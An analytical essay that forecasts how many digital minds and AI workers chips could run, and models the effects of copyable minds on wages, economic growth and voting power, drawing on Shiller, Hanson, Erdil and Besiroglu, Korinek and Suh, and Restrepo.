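About 40 million H100-equivalents should be running at the end of 2026. Dividing the number of chips needed by this number gives the required growth factor, and the base-2 logarithm of that factor gives the number of doublings. In the slow trend, the stock grows 1.3-fold a year and doubles every 2.6 years. In the fast trend, it grows at the current rate of 2.5-fold a year and doubles every nine months.

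The table shows how many years it would take for the whole stock of chips to be able to run eight billion minds. The columns with efficiency gains assume that the number of chips needed per mind also falls by a factor of 1.7 each year. That is roughly the rate for language models but optimistic for emulations, which have to keep the brain's design.

| Eight billion of | Doublings without gains | Slow trend | Slow, with gains | Fast trend | Fast, with gains |
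|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulations at 20,000 chips | 21.9 | 58 | 19 | 17 | 11 |
| Minds at one chip | 7.6 | 20 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| AI workers at 14.6 per chip | 3.8 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

If minds get only 1% of the stock, each row requires another 6.6 doublings. Without efficiency gains, those doublings add 18 years on the slow trend and five on the fast one.

The 17-year forecast for emulations is unrealistic because the fast trend it assumes would use today's entire electricity supply by about 2034, even with the usual improvement in compute per watt. If memory bandwidth is the limit, growth is only 1.8-fold a year and the forecast rises from 17 years to 26.

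Some companies' spending on compute is growing faster than the fast trend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But part of that growth only moves chips from other users to these companies, without adding to the total.

### How many digital minds people would want

These calculations estimate how many minds chips could run. In a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller also estimates how many of these minds people would want. On the study's trait-based measure of mindedness, where 1 is the maximum, characters living in simulated worlds score 0.87. Virtual researchers score 0.36, because research may not require them to have a personality or lasting goals of their own.

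Shiller makes a separate forecast for each use, including friends, teachers, employees, robot pets and military drones. A program draws random values for the date of the first viable product, the number of potential buyers, how quickly they adopt it, the maximum share who will ever adopt it, and how many each buyer owns. It also draws the fraction of products that would qualify as minds. Repeating this many times gives a range of outcomes for each year. For robot pets, Shiller assumes that no viable product ever appears in half the runs. In the rest, the first one appears around 2028 to 2032, and about a tenth of the world's pet owners are potential buyers.

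Adding up all the uses gives these totals:

| Year | Sum of medians | Sum of means | Sum of 97.5th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 8.0 billion | 63 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12.1 billion | 91 billion |

The means are much higher than the medians because several uses would probably involve few or no digital minds but might involve billions. The median number of virtual employees in 2050 is zero, because companies may automate office work with systems that don't qualify as minds, but the mean is 1.3 billion. Simulated characters also have a median of zero, with a mean of 3.6 billion. Virtual employees, simulated characters, researchers and role-play partners together account for about two thirds of the total mean.

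The total in the first column is probably below the true median, because medians don't simply add. Suppose two independent products each have a 40% chance of producing a billion minds and otherwise produce none. Each has a median of zero, so the medians add up to zero. But there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, so the median of the total is a billion. The total in the last column is probably too high, because it assumes that every use reaches its upper limit at once. Means can be added, but these means depend heavily on unlikely outcomes.

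Shiller expects demand to matter more than compute because chipmakers have generally managed to supply what people would pay for, while people's wants have limits. For example, one person can use only so many virtual friends. Stigma could lower demand further, and companies might make their products less human-like to avoid that stigma. Research and planning could absorb almost any amount of computation, but they may not need digital minds.

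This argument is convincing as long as people decide how many minds to make, but it would fail if minds could copy themselves. In Shiller's model, the mean estimate for 2050 is 2 million "free agents", which pursue their own goals without an assigned role. The model does not include their reproduction, which Shiller says could lead to very large numbers if it is not regulated.

### How many the hardware would allow

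The study's second method is the population formula without a speed term. In its worked example, 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s supports 20,000 minds at 10^18 FLOP/s per mind. The text mistakenly says two thousand, but the figure printed beside it, 2 × 10^4, is correct.

The capacity estimate starts from 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 2025, or about 13 million H100-equivalents, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of the number chipmakers sold that year. The five scenarios differ in how long chips keep improving and production keeps rising. In the moderate scenario, capacity reaches 620 million H100-equivalents in 2030 and 33 billion in 2050. The slow trend gives 22 billion in 2050, so the moderate scenario is a reasonable long-run forecast.

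Shiller considers two figures for the computation per mind. One is the usual 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain. The other is 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, needs to process 100 tokens a second. The study's summary uses only the lower figure, so the table adds results for the brain figure from elsewhere in the study.

| Year | Moderate growth, 0.01% share, small model | Same, brain | Rather optimistic growth, 0.1% share, small model | Same, brain |
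|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 44 million | 62,000 | 508 million | 711,000 |
| 2040 | 1.7 billion | 2.3 million | 113 billion | 158 million |
| 2050 | 2.3 billion | 3.3 million | 284 billion | 397 million |

Switching from the small model to the brain divides every result by about 700. A larger model, Llama-3 405B, would be a useful middle case, but the study appears to overstate its compute requirement tenfold. Shiller's own rule of two FLOP per parameter per token gives 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s for 100 tokens a second, whereas the study lists 8 × 10^14.

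Shiller concludes that compute is unlikely to be a hard limit, which seems right for small minds. If each mind instead needs as much computation as a brain, running the median 1.3 billion at once in 2050 would take 4% of the capacity in the moderate scenario. That share is 40 times the top of the range Shiller considers most plausible, but many minds would be idle most of the time, and high demand would draw in more chips. The mean of 12 billion would take 37% of capacity, and the 91 billion in the last column of the demand table would take almost three times the capacity available.

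Compute puts a hard limit on the number of emulations. All the computing capacity in the moderate projection for 2050 could run about 1.6 million. The study's closest category to emulations is avatars, which stand in for people after they die and could be either uploads or models trained on records of their lives. It projects a mean of 344,000 avatars in 2050. If all of them were emulations running in real time, they would occupy a fifth of the world's computing capacity, so nearly all would have to be trained models.

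### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. This definition excludes a charming robot pet that feels nothing, which Shiller could count as a digital mind.

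The median respondent thought digital minds were 90% likely to be possible in principle and 73% likely to be created at some point. The median probabilities of the first one existing by a given year were:

| By 2025 | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 65% |

The survey's respondents then had to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, and estimate how quickly digital minds' total capacity for welfare would grow to match that of different numbers of humans.

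| Humans matched | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, excluding "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 13 |
| 1 million | 2 | 33 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 89 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 498 |

A few very slow forecasts raise the means. Respondents who expected rapid growth pointed out that developers could copy the first digital mind cheaply and run it on chips they already had. Others expected weak demand, government limits or energy shortages to slow the growth. The question's assumption that digital minds arrive by 2040 also favours fast growth, because minds that arrive by then would probably be fairly easy to make.

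The hardware could support the median forecasts up to about a billion minds. Suppose the first digital mind arrives in 2040 and each mind needs one H100. On the slow trend, a billion minds at the end of 2045 would use 17% of the chip stock, and a trillion in 2050 would need 46 times the stock. Going from a billion to a trillion in five years requires about fourfold growth a year, which is close to the fast trend with efficiency gains. But chip production cannot stay on the fast trend into the 2040s without far more electricity than the world now produces.

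Caviola and Saad asked respondents which type of digital mind would come first, but not what share of digital minds would be emulations. The median probability of coming first was 15% for brain simulations and 50% for machine-learning systems. The mean for brain simulations was 18%, or a little under a quarter if cases where digital minds never exist are excluded. Respondents considered brain simulations the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, at 88% compared with 70% for machine learning. Even if a brain simulation came first, emulations could remain a tiny minority because each needs so many chips.

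The survey's forecasts of what digital minds will do also differ from Shiller's medians, in which social uses dominate. The median respondent expected only 10% of digital minds to be designed for social interaction ten years after the first digital mind, though about a third of respondents expected a majority. The survey is closer to Shiller's means, in which employees, researchers and simulated characters matter more.

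Caviola and Saad warn that people who consider digital minds likely or important were probably overrepresented in the survey. So it is better evidence of what people who take the subject seriously believe than of when digital minds will arrive.

### Which inputs drive the disagreement

The next table compares the ranges of the main inputs. The figures come from Shiller, except the one for the emulation, which is the compute of 20,000 H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

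| Input | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per mind | 1.4 × 10^12 (small language model) | 2 × 10^19 (emulation) | 14 million |
| Share of compute running minds | 0.001% | 10% | 10,000 |
| World FLOP/s in 2030 | 7.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 14 |
| World FLOP/s in 2050 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 30,000 |

Better forecasts of chip production would hardly narrow the range of projected populations for 2030, because nearly all the disagreement is about what counts as a mind, how much computation it needs and how many people will want one. By 2050, differences in hardware growth compound enough to matter more than the share of computing used to run minds. Computation per mind is still the largest source of disagreement, but much of its range comes from comparing different kinds of systems, such as emulations and small chatbots. Forecasters can remove most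 of that range by specifying which kind they mean.

### When digital minds could outnumber people

The dates below are when each count would pass today's human population of eight billion. The projections from the compute stock leave out efficiency gains. They assume that AI workers run on 20% of the stock, roughly the share that the five leading developers might use for inference, and other minds on 1%.

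| What the forecast counts | Fast or high case | Slow or low case |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers | 2031 | 2043 |
| AI minds at one chip each | 2037 | 2064 |
| Digital minds, Shiller | 2045 (means) | After 2050 (medians) |
| Conscious digital minds, Caviola and Saad | About 2046, if the first arrives in 2040 | Never |
| Emulations at 20,000 chips each | Not before the 2060s | About 2100 |

The survey date is interpolated between the median answers for a billion and a trillion humans, and it refers to welfare capacity rather than the number of minds. The fast trend alone would give 2048 for eight billion emulations, but an electricity supply the size of today's could not run that many until the 2060s if compute per watt keeps improving at its current rate.

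The date for AI workers is the best supported, because it extends measurements of existing systems over only a few doublings. It counts only labour on tasks that AI can do. If the most capable workers keep needing 1.5 times as much computation each year, their number grows 1.7-fold a year and passes eight billion around the end of 2034 instead of in 2031. In either case, AI could be doing as much work as eight billion people even if few or no AI systems met Shiller's definition of a digital mind.

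If distillation made an emulation small enough to fit on 125 chips, emulations would number eight billion around 2083 under the slow trend, instead of 2102. Copies of one person could share parameters, so a population copied from a few people could reach eight billion much sooner than one in which every mind came from a different brain.

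## What rapidly copied workers would do to wages and growth

AI workers could outnumber people by the early 2030s if chip production keeps growing at its current rate. Their effect on human wages would depend mainly on what each one costs to run. An employer who can rent a digital worker for $10 an hour has little reason to pay a person $50 for the same work. Economists largely accept this reasoning, but they disagree about how much work it applies to and whether the resulting growth would leave people richer.

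### The wage ceiling

Suppose a digital worker runs on n chips, each renting for r dollars an hour, and does everything a person does in some job equally well. The person's hourly wage w then cannot stay above the digital worker's running cost:

**w ≤ n × r**

If a person's wage were higher than the cost of a digital worker doing the same job, employers would switch to digital workers until the wage came down. Digital workers that cost more than people would not push wages down.

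Today, an emulation would be far too expensive to affect wages. On 20,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour, 800 times a $50 wage. That gap would close in 26 years if a dollar rented 30% more computing each year, or in 10 if the cost halved every year. Running the emulation at five times real time, about the most those chips might manage, would cut the cost to $8,000 per subjective hour and shorten the 26 years by about six.

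Electricity makes the ten-year path unlikely. The 20,000 chips and their servers draw about 25 megawatts, which costs $2,000 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the chips were free, the emulation would cost 40 times as much as the person. If compute per watt keeps improving by 34% a year, the electricity will still cost about $110 an hour after ten years.

Chip rents have also risen recently. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks prices posted by 75 providers. The median for the H100's generation rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, and the median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in H100 rents and attributes it to a surge in demand for AI models.

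AI workers are much cheaper than human workers. Epoch AI estimates that a coding task that would take an engineer an hour costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. At 14.6 AI workers per chip, one chip does almost five hours of human work every hour, so the hardware costs about 41 cents per hour of human work.

| Digital worker | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|
| Emulation on 20,000 chips | $40,000 |
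| Distilled emulation on 125 chips | $250 |
| Mind on one chip | $2 |
| GPT-5 on hour-long coding tasks, list price | $1 to $10 |
| AI worker, hardware only | $0.41 |

AI loses some of this advantage on longer tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divides the cost of a task by the hours a person would need to complete it. By this measure, GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is more than many engineers earn. Analysts disagree about whether newer models have the same problem. Other analyses of METR's data find that AI's cost relative to human cost has not risen from one leading model to the next, even though the tasks have become longer.

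AI may have no cost advantage over people in open-ended research. The Decoder describes a 2026 test in which METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to speed up an already highly optimised program. People needed about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR estimated that an employer could spend between nothing and $3,300, depending on the model, before a person became the cheaper choice. METR considers the human figure very uncertain, and developers have since released stronger models.

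The ceiling therefore applies task by task. A programmer who does both routine fixes and open-ended design might lose the income from the fixes but earn more from the design, if cheap fixes lead companies to start more projects.

### Hanson's growth model

The simplest model of the whole transition comes from Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 2001:

**Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, with L = H + U**

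Y is output, A is the general level of technology, K is ordinary capital such as factories, and M is ordinary computers. Labour, L, is human labour, H, plus the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace people, U. The exponents measure how much each input contributes.

At first, intelligent machines cost more than they could earn, so nobody builds any. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors buy intelligent machines until a machine's earnings just cover its price. People doing the same work earn the same as the machines, so from then on human wages fall as fast as computer prices.

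Growth also changes. With g for growth rates and p for the rate at which computer prices fall:

**g of Y = (g of A + a × g of H + m × p) / (1 − β − m)**

Here a is the contribution of labour that only people supply, and m is the contribution of computers. Before the transition a is 0.25 and m is 0.02. Afterwards a is zero and m is 0.27, because machines have taken over labour's contribution. Hanson assumes that technology improves 1% a year, population grows 1.5%, β is 0.5, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p 34.7%:

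- Before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / 0.48 = 4.3%, so output doubles every 16 years
- After: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / 0.23 = 45%, so output doubles every 18 months

Growth speeds up partly because labour now gets cheaper as quickly as computers do, and partly because the economy can reinvest its output in more workers, which is why the denominator is smaller. With these values, the number of workers grows 2.2-fold a year, while each worker's pay halves every two years.

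In one variation of Hanson's model, people keep a fifth of labour's contribution (0.05 out of 0.25), perhaps because customers like being served by a human. Output then doubles every 27 months instead of 18, and human wages rise along with output. In another, machines take over one type of job at a time. If people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years, assuming output per person grew 22% a year meanwhile.

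A third version, in which technology improves with production experience, is much less stable. Lowering the human contribution from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth keeps accelerating. Because such small changes matter so much, the model is a poor guide to the actual growth rate.

The basic version gives more modest results but still assumes that factories can produce new machines instantly and that machines never wear out. In this version, output doubles every 18 months, or every two years if a dollar buys only 30% more computing each year. Hanson's paper cites a projection from economic history that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, which has not happened.

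### The em economy

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a much faster economy in which brain emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. Employers can copy any em that accepts a job, so competition pushes pay down to the cost of running one more copy. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, most ems earn just enough to pay for energy and rented hardware, and faster ems pay more. Pay could fall this far even if most people refused such terms, since Hanson expects that copies of about 1,000 people could fill all the jobs.

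Hanson writes in his summary that humans live comfortably on the margins of this society. They no longer earn wages, but their investments grow with the economy.

Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or faster, based on earlier changes in growth. He argues in Angle Journal (2015) that each new age began within one doubling time of the old economy and grew more than a hundred times faster. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so a hundredfold speed-up would cut the doubling time to under two months.

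The economist Bryan Caplan objects on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim for which Hanson lacks extraordinary evidence. The objection is strong because the pattern rests on only two earlier transitions, to farming and to industry, and Hanson's own formal model gives a doubling time of 18 months rather than one month.

### Why growth could accelerate

Companies today can't build more workers the way they build machines, so each extra machine eventually adds less output. Digital workers would remove that limit, because output could pay for more workers, who would produce more output. The economy could then grow as fast as it could build their hardware. If the workers also did research, growth could accelerate.

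Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask when growth would reach 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. In their first model, output is A × K^β, where K includes AI workers as well as other capital. Some output pays for research that raises A, but ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if

**λ/φ + β > 1**

The ratio λ/φ measures how much technology improves in the long run when research effort increases. It is the same kind of ratio as r in the model of AI research, but for the whole economy. The best estimate for the United States is about 0.32, so β only has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. This means that doubling all the machines and AI workers only has to raise output by more than about 60%.

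Their second model leaves out research altogether. With a share s of output invested, growth still exceeds 30% a year if the hardware for one AI worker costs no more than

**s^(10/7) × $150,000**

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that each worker would cost $15,000, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per worker. At that cost, their condition requires a saving rate of 20%. The table applies the same condition to other kinds of worker, with H100s at $26,000 each. A mind or robot that runs around the clock counts as three workers. The robot's price is Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for an industrial welding robot.

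| Worker | Hardware cost per worker | Saving rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI worker, 14.6 per chip | $1,800 | 4.5% |
| Mind on one chip | $8,700 | 14% |
| Robot costing $100,000 | $33,000 | 35% |
| Emulation on 20,000 chips | $170 million | Impossible |

If the hardware lost 30% of its value each year, which is plausible for AI chips, the required saving rates would double. The first row also assumes that AI workers can do every job, which today's can't. Still, the comparison suggests that robot costs could limit growth more than chip costs. Even in an economy that invested all its output, emulations would have to become over 1,000 times cheaper to drive such growth.

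Epoch AI identifies a further reason for acceleration. A developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, so a better training run improves every copy. If T is the compute used for training and I the compute used to run copies, output is proportional to

**I × T^c**

The exponent c measures how much running compute a developer can save by training more. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling a company's chips doubles both its training compute (T) and its running compute (I), so output quadruples when c is 1.

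Epoch AI then imagines an economy in which AI workers make only chips. It suggests that each doubling of the chip stock would also double T, the total training compute to date, and multiply the growth rate by 2^c. Under its equations, however, T grows more slowly than the stock, so growth accelerates less. When c is 1, each doubling of the stock eventually raises the growth rate by about 41%. If one doubling took 12 months, the next two would take 8.5 and 6 months.

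More training compute can replace running compute only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, and every task needs some minimum amount of computation. The calculation also ignores prices, even though a large increase in AI output would make each additional unit less valuable.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a calmer conclusion. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, including research, output grows at

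**compute growth × (1 + 1/β)**

In this formula, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is faster than before but doesn't accelerate, because Restrepo assumes the compute stock grows at a fixed rate. In the other models, a richer economy can buy chips faster. The fixed rate is more realistic while a shortage of factories and power stations limits the supply of compute, but over decades the economy could build more of both.

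The difference matters less than it seems, because Restrepo's formula still gives growth of about 41% a year if 1/β is 0.32 and the compute stock grows only 1.3-fold a year. It matters more whether AI can do all the work that growth depends on.

### What could slow growth

Some tasks may remain human because AI can't do them or because the law requires a person. The cost depends on how well other work can make up for them. In a third model, Erdil and Besiroglu let f be the share of tasks that stay human and ρ a negative number, further below zero when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. If the other tasks become almost free, output rises by a factor of

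**f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)**

With f at 10% and ρ at −1, output rises 100-fold. If that took 20 years, growth would average about 26% a year. With f at 25% and ρ at −2, output rises only eightfold, or about 11% a year over the same period. The second case would prevent explosive growth, though Erdil and Besiroglu consider such values pessimistic.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives more weight to such bottlenecks. As automation makes some goods cheap, they become a smaller part of the economy, and essential services that are hard to automate, such as health care and education, come to dominate it. The magazine forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end of that range.

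It also points out that earlier technologies spread slowly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in American industry until about 1920. The microprocessor came out in 1971, but only 20 million personal computers were sold in 1990.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that slow automation would not necessarily keep growth slow. If tasks depend on one another, automating the last few removes the last bottlenecks, so most of the gain comes near the end. They also doubt that full automation would take more than 30 to 40 years once AI has begun to speed up growth. Their argument is convincing only if full automation eventually happens, because the late gains would never come if a few essential tasks always needed people.

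Energy and land set more distant limits. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, energy use could grow about 1,000-fold before it matched the sunlight that reaches Earth, and built-up land could grow almost 100-fold. The table shows how long it would take to reach these limits if both grew in proportion to output.

| Growth of output | Energy use up 1,000-fold | Built-up land up 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
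| 30% a year | 26 years | 18 years |
| Doubling every 18 months (Hanson's 2001 model) | 15 years | 10 years |
| Doubling every month (*The Age of Em*) | 10 months | 7 months |

These limits allow a decade or more of explosive growth, but less than a year of monthly doubling unless each unit of output needs far fewer resources. The speed of construction may limit growth sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's economy grew around 10% a year while it caught up with richer countries, and that growth peaked at about 15%. They argue that AI could help double that rate. But China could copy factories and power grids already designed elsewhere, whereas a world growing at 30% a year would have to invent much of what it built.

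Governments could also restrict AI or the copying of minds. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such limits to delay growth more than prevent it, because any country that allowed AI workers would gain so much. They compare the limits to England's bans, from the 1780s to the 1840s, on skilled workers and machines leaving the country. Smugglers got both out anyway, and England repealed the bans. Hanson similarly told Gizmodo that a minimum wage for ems would make a country less competitive, and that employers would evade it with hidden copies unless enforcement was draconian.

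Hidden copies are a serious problem only if each one draws little power. A full emulation would draw as much power as a small town, so an inspector with access to electricity records could find it. A distilled emulation on 125 chips would draw about 160 kilowatts, so an operator could hide it in an ordinary data centre, as they could AI workers.

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine such objections and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. AI has since become able to do research tasks that take a skilled person several days. This makes slow automation less likely, but we can infer little from it about robots, construction or regulation.

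### What happens to human wages

Fast growth doesn't guarantee good wages. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Automation raises wages at first, because plentiful capital can take on more tasks, which makes the whole economy more productive. But it also crowds people into fewer and fewer tasks, where their labour becomes less scarce, and eventually this effect wins and wages fall. With K units of capital and L of labour, wages reach their lowest point when the automated share of tasks is

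**(K/L) / (1 + K/L)**

Beyond this threshold, output is A × (K + L), so a worker adds only as much output as a unit of capital and earns only as much. The threshold is 50% with equal amounts of capital and labour. With ten times as much capital as labour, it is 91%, and total wages fall by about 85% as automation rises from 83% to 91% of tasks. Wages could therefore collapse while about a tenth of tasks still required people.

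More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether investment outpaces automation. In Korinek and Suh's main simulation, capital and output eventually grow 18% a year. If some tasks are always left for people, wages can keep rising as long as the share of those tasks shrinks by less than 18% a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones, and wages start to recover around the ninth year.

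Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that minerals or land receive 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even if automation continues at its traditional pace, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a unit of capital.

Restrepo is more optimistic. In this model a person's wage cannot exceed

**W = A × the compute needed to do the person's most demanding task**

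Total output is A × (Q + H), where A is what one unit of compute earns, Q is the compute stock, and H is the compute equivalent of all human workers. The same wage ceiling applies, with the rent on compute set by what chips can produce. Labour's share of income can't exceed H / (Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows.

At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, eight billion people are equivalent to 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. The chips running at the end of 2026 supply about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s, so people would still account for 99.5% of the combined total. Chips would match people after about six years if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, or after about 20 years if it grew 1.3-fold a year.

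Restrepo also shows that if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, workers' total wages would never fall below their level before human-level AI. If they did, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages. A real zone without AI would also need land, energy and factories, and the owners of AI could outbid the workers for them. Restrepo acknowledges this limit but argues that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. Workers who owned none of those resources could still end up with less income than before.

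Even where total wages hold up, individual workers' wages could fall suddenly. Restrepo finds that if chips are plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, a group's wages drop at once when AI learns the last task only that group could do. If chips are scarce, companies automate more gradually and wages change smoothly.

People might keep many of their current jobs. Restrepo suggests the economy could grow without more hospitality, live performance or crafts, so companies might use their compute elsewhere and leave this work to people. But these jobs would survive because workers' wages would be lower than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which society might reserve for humans. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even if machines could do every job.

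Wages could also rise above the ceiling if machines were good but imperfect substitutes for people. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* gives an example of an economy that could run without workers, but in which each worker still adds something that more capital can't exactly replace. Wages then rise as capital grows, although labour's share of income becomes small. Trammell and Korinek conclude in their survey that full automation would reliably speed up growth and reduce labour's share, while wages could rise or fall depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

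### Who owns the machines

All these models shift income from labour to capital, so how most people fare depends on what they own. Suppose someone earns $50,000 in wages and $5,000 from investments when Hanson's transition begins. Wages halve every two years, while investment income grows as fast as the economy, at 45% a year. Total income falls to about $37,000 after two years, then rises to $43,000 after four and $81,000 after six. Someone with the same starting wage but no investments has an income of about $6,000 after six years. The investor also has to reinvest as much as other owners do, or their share of the economy shrinks.

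*Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, a 2018 International Monetary Fund paper by Berg, Buffie and Zanna, models how automation affects growth, wages and inequality. Only capitalists and skilled workers save in the model, so other workers own no robots and receive no income from them. Automation increases both growth and inequality. Real wages fall before they recover, which can take generations.

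In 2025, Restrepo suggested two remedies. Governments could tax the owners of compute and pay everyone a universal income, or they could treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out its returns. The first option leaves ownership as it is and requires a government to keep collecting the tax. The second gives people a claim on the chips themselves, but the government would have to buy or build a large share of them. This second option would be easier to set up while compute still earns a small share of total income.

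The weakest part of Hanson's argument that humans would benefit from an em economy is its assumption that they already own capital. Many people have almost no savings, and an economy that doubled every month would leave them little time to acquire any.

### Whether emulations could compete with AI

*The Age of Em* predicts that emulations will arrive before other kinds of AI can do most human jobs. If human-level AI comes first, as now seems likely, emulations would have to compete with it for work and chips. The chips needed to run one emulation could do roughly 100,000 times as much work if they ran AI instead.

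More capable AI would make emulations more expensive as long as chips were scarce. Each chip does almost five hours of AI work every hour, so if AI workers could do any job that pays $50 an hour, a chip could earn its owner up to about $240 an hour. Owners would charge emulations the same rent, and at that rate a full emulation would cost almost $5 million an hour. The rent would fall as factories made more chips, but lower rent would make AI workers cheaper too.

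Employers might still pay for emulations where AI was unreliable, because a good emulation would have the full range of one person's skills from its first day. But at $40,000 an hour, it would cost about 300 times as much as GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, even with GPT-5 at Ord's figure of $120 an hour. And where AI can't do the work at all, a living person can usually do it for far less than an emulation would cost.

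In another Econlib post, Caplan argues that employers who can choose whom to copy will probably pick the most robot-like people they can find, humble workaholics with little personal life. The resulting ems would differ little from purpose-built AI. That weakens Hanson's predictions about em society, which rely on ems behaving like ordinary humans, and it removes much of the reason to pay extra for an em.

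The remaining demand would be for emulations of particular people. A company might want its dead founder's judgement, or readers might want a novelist to finish a series. A historian might want to question someone about events that nobody recorded. Researchers could pay to study how a human mind works from the inside. AI trained on the person's writing would be a cheap alternative for the company and the readers, but it couldn't supply memories the person never wrote down. At today's prices, an emulation that worked 2,000 hours a year and gave up its chips when it wasn't working would cost $80 million, so only a few people's work could justify one.

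Emulations might not be able to take jobs reserved for humans. In Hanson's example, there is extra demand for human service because being served by a real person carries status, but customers might not see an emulation as a real person. A society that wanted human judges would have to decide whether an emulated judge counted as human.

The largest market for emulations might be people who want to go on living after their bodies die. With enough savings, they wouldn't need to earn their running costs. At today's chip rental prices, running a full emulation continuously would cost about $350 million a year, which would take $7 billion in savings earning 5%. On 125 chips it would cost $2.2 million a year and take $44 million. If distillation ever fitted a person onto a single chip, the cost would be about $17,500 a year, which many retired people could afford.

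## How political power could shift if digital minds outnumber people

An emulation of a person might expect to keep the vote that person had. One extra voter would change almost nothing, but digital minds can copy themselves, and if a democracy gave every copy a vote, power would shift to whoever made copies fastest. Denying digital minds the vote would avoid this, but their work would still add to the power of whoever owned the chips they ran on.

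### Outvoting a country

Suppose 150 million people vote, about as many as in the 2024 US presidential election. A group that starts with n members and doubles every T years matches them after this many years:

**T × log₂(150,000,000 / n)**

A single mind needs 27.2 doublings, a group of 1,000 needs 17.2, and a group of a million needs 7.2.

| How fast the group grows | From 1 mind | From 1,000 | From 1 million |
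|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year, fast for a human population | 637 years | 403 years | 169 years |
| 1.3-fold a year (slow trend in chips) | 72 years | 45 years | 19 years |
| 2.5-fold a year (current trend in chips) | 21 years | 13 years | 5.5 years |
| Doubling every day on chips already installed | 27 days | 17 days | 7 days |

The 150 million minds in the last row would need 150 million chips if each mind fits on one chip. That is almost four times as many chips as are expected to be running at the end of 2026. At current growth, the world would have that many in mid-2028. The same number of full emulations would need 3 trillion chips, so for now the problem concerns AI systems and emulations compressed to fit on far fewer chips.

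Swinging a close election would take far fewer copies than outnumbering people. If one side leads by 1.5 percentage points among 150 million voters, 2.25 million new votes for the other side would erase the lead. Renting a chip for each new voter for 24 hours, at $2 an hour, would cost about $108 million, much less than a US presidential campaign spends. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that if people could duplicate themselves, countries would change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most copies.

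### Politics at digital speed

A group with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running more minds and running them faster. It would run as many as its memory could hold if it wanted to win votes, and fewer at higher speed if it wanted to win arguments.

The table shows how much subjective time fast minds would experience. The last column is based on an assumed rate of one war, revolution or mass seizure of property every 50 subjective years.

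| Speed-up | A four-year term | A 60-day public consultation | Upheavals in an 80-year human life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 60 days | 1.6 |
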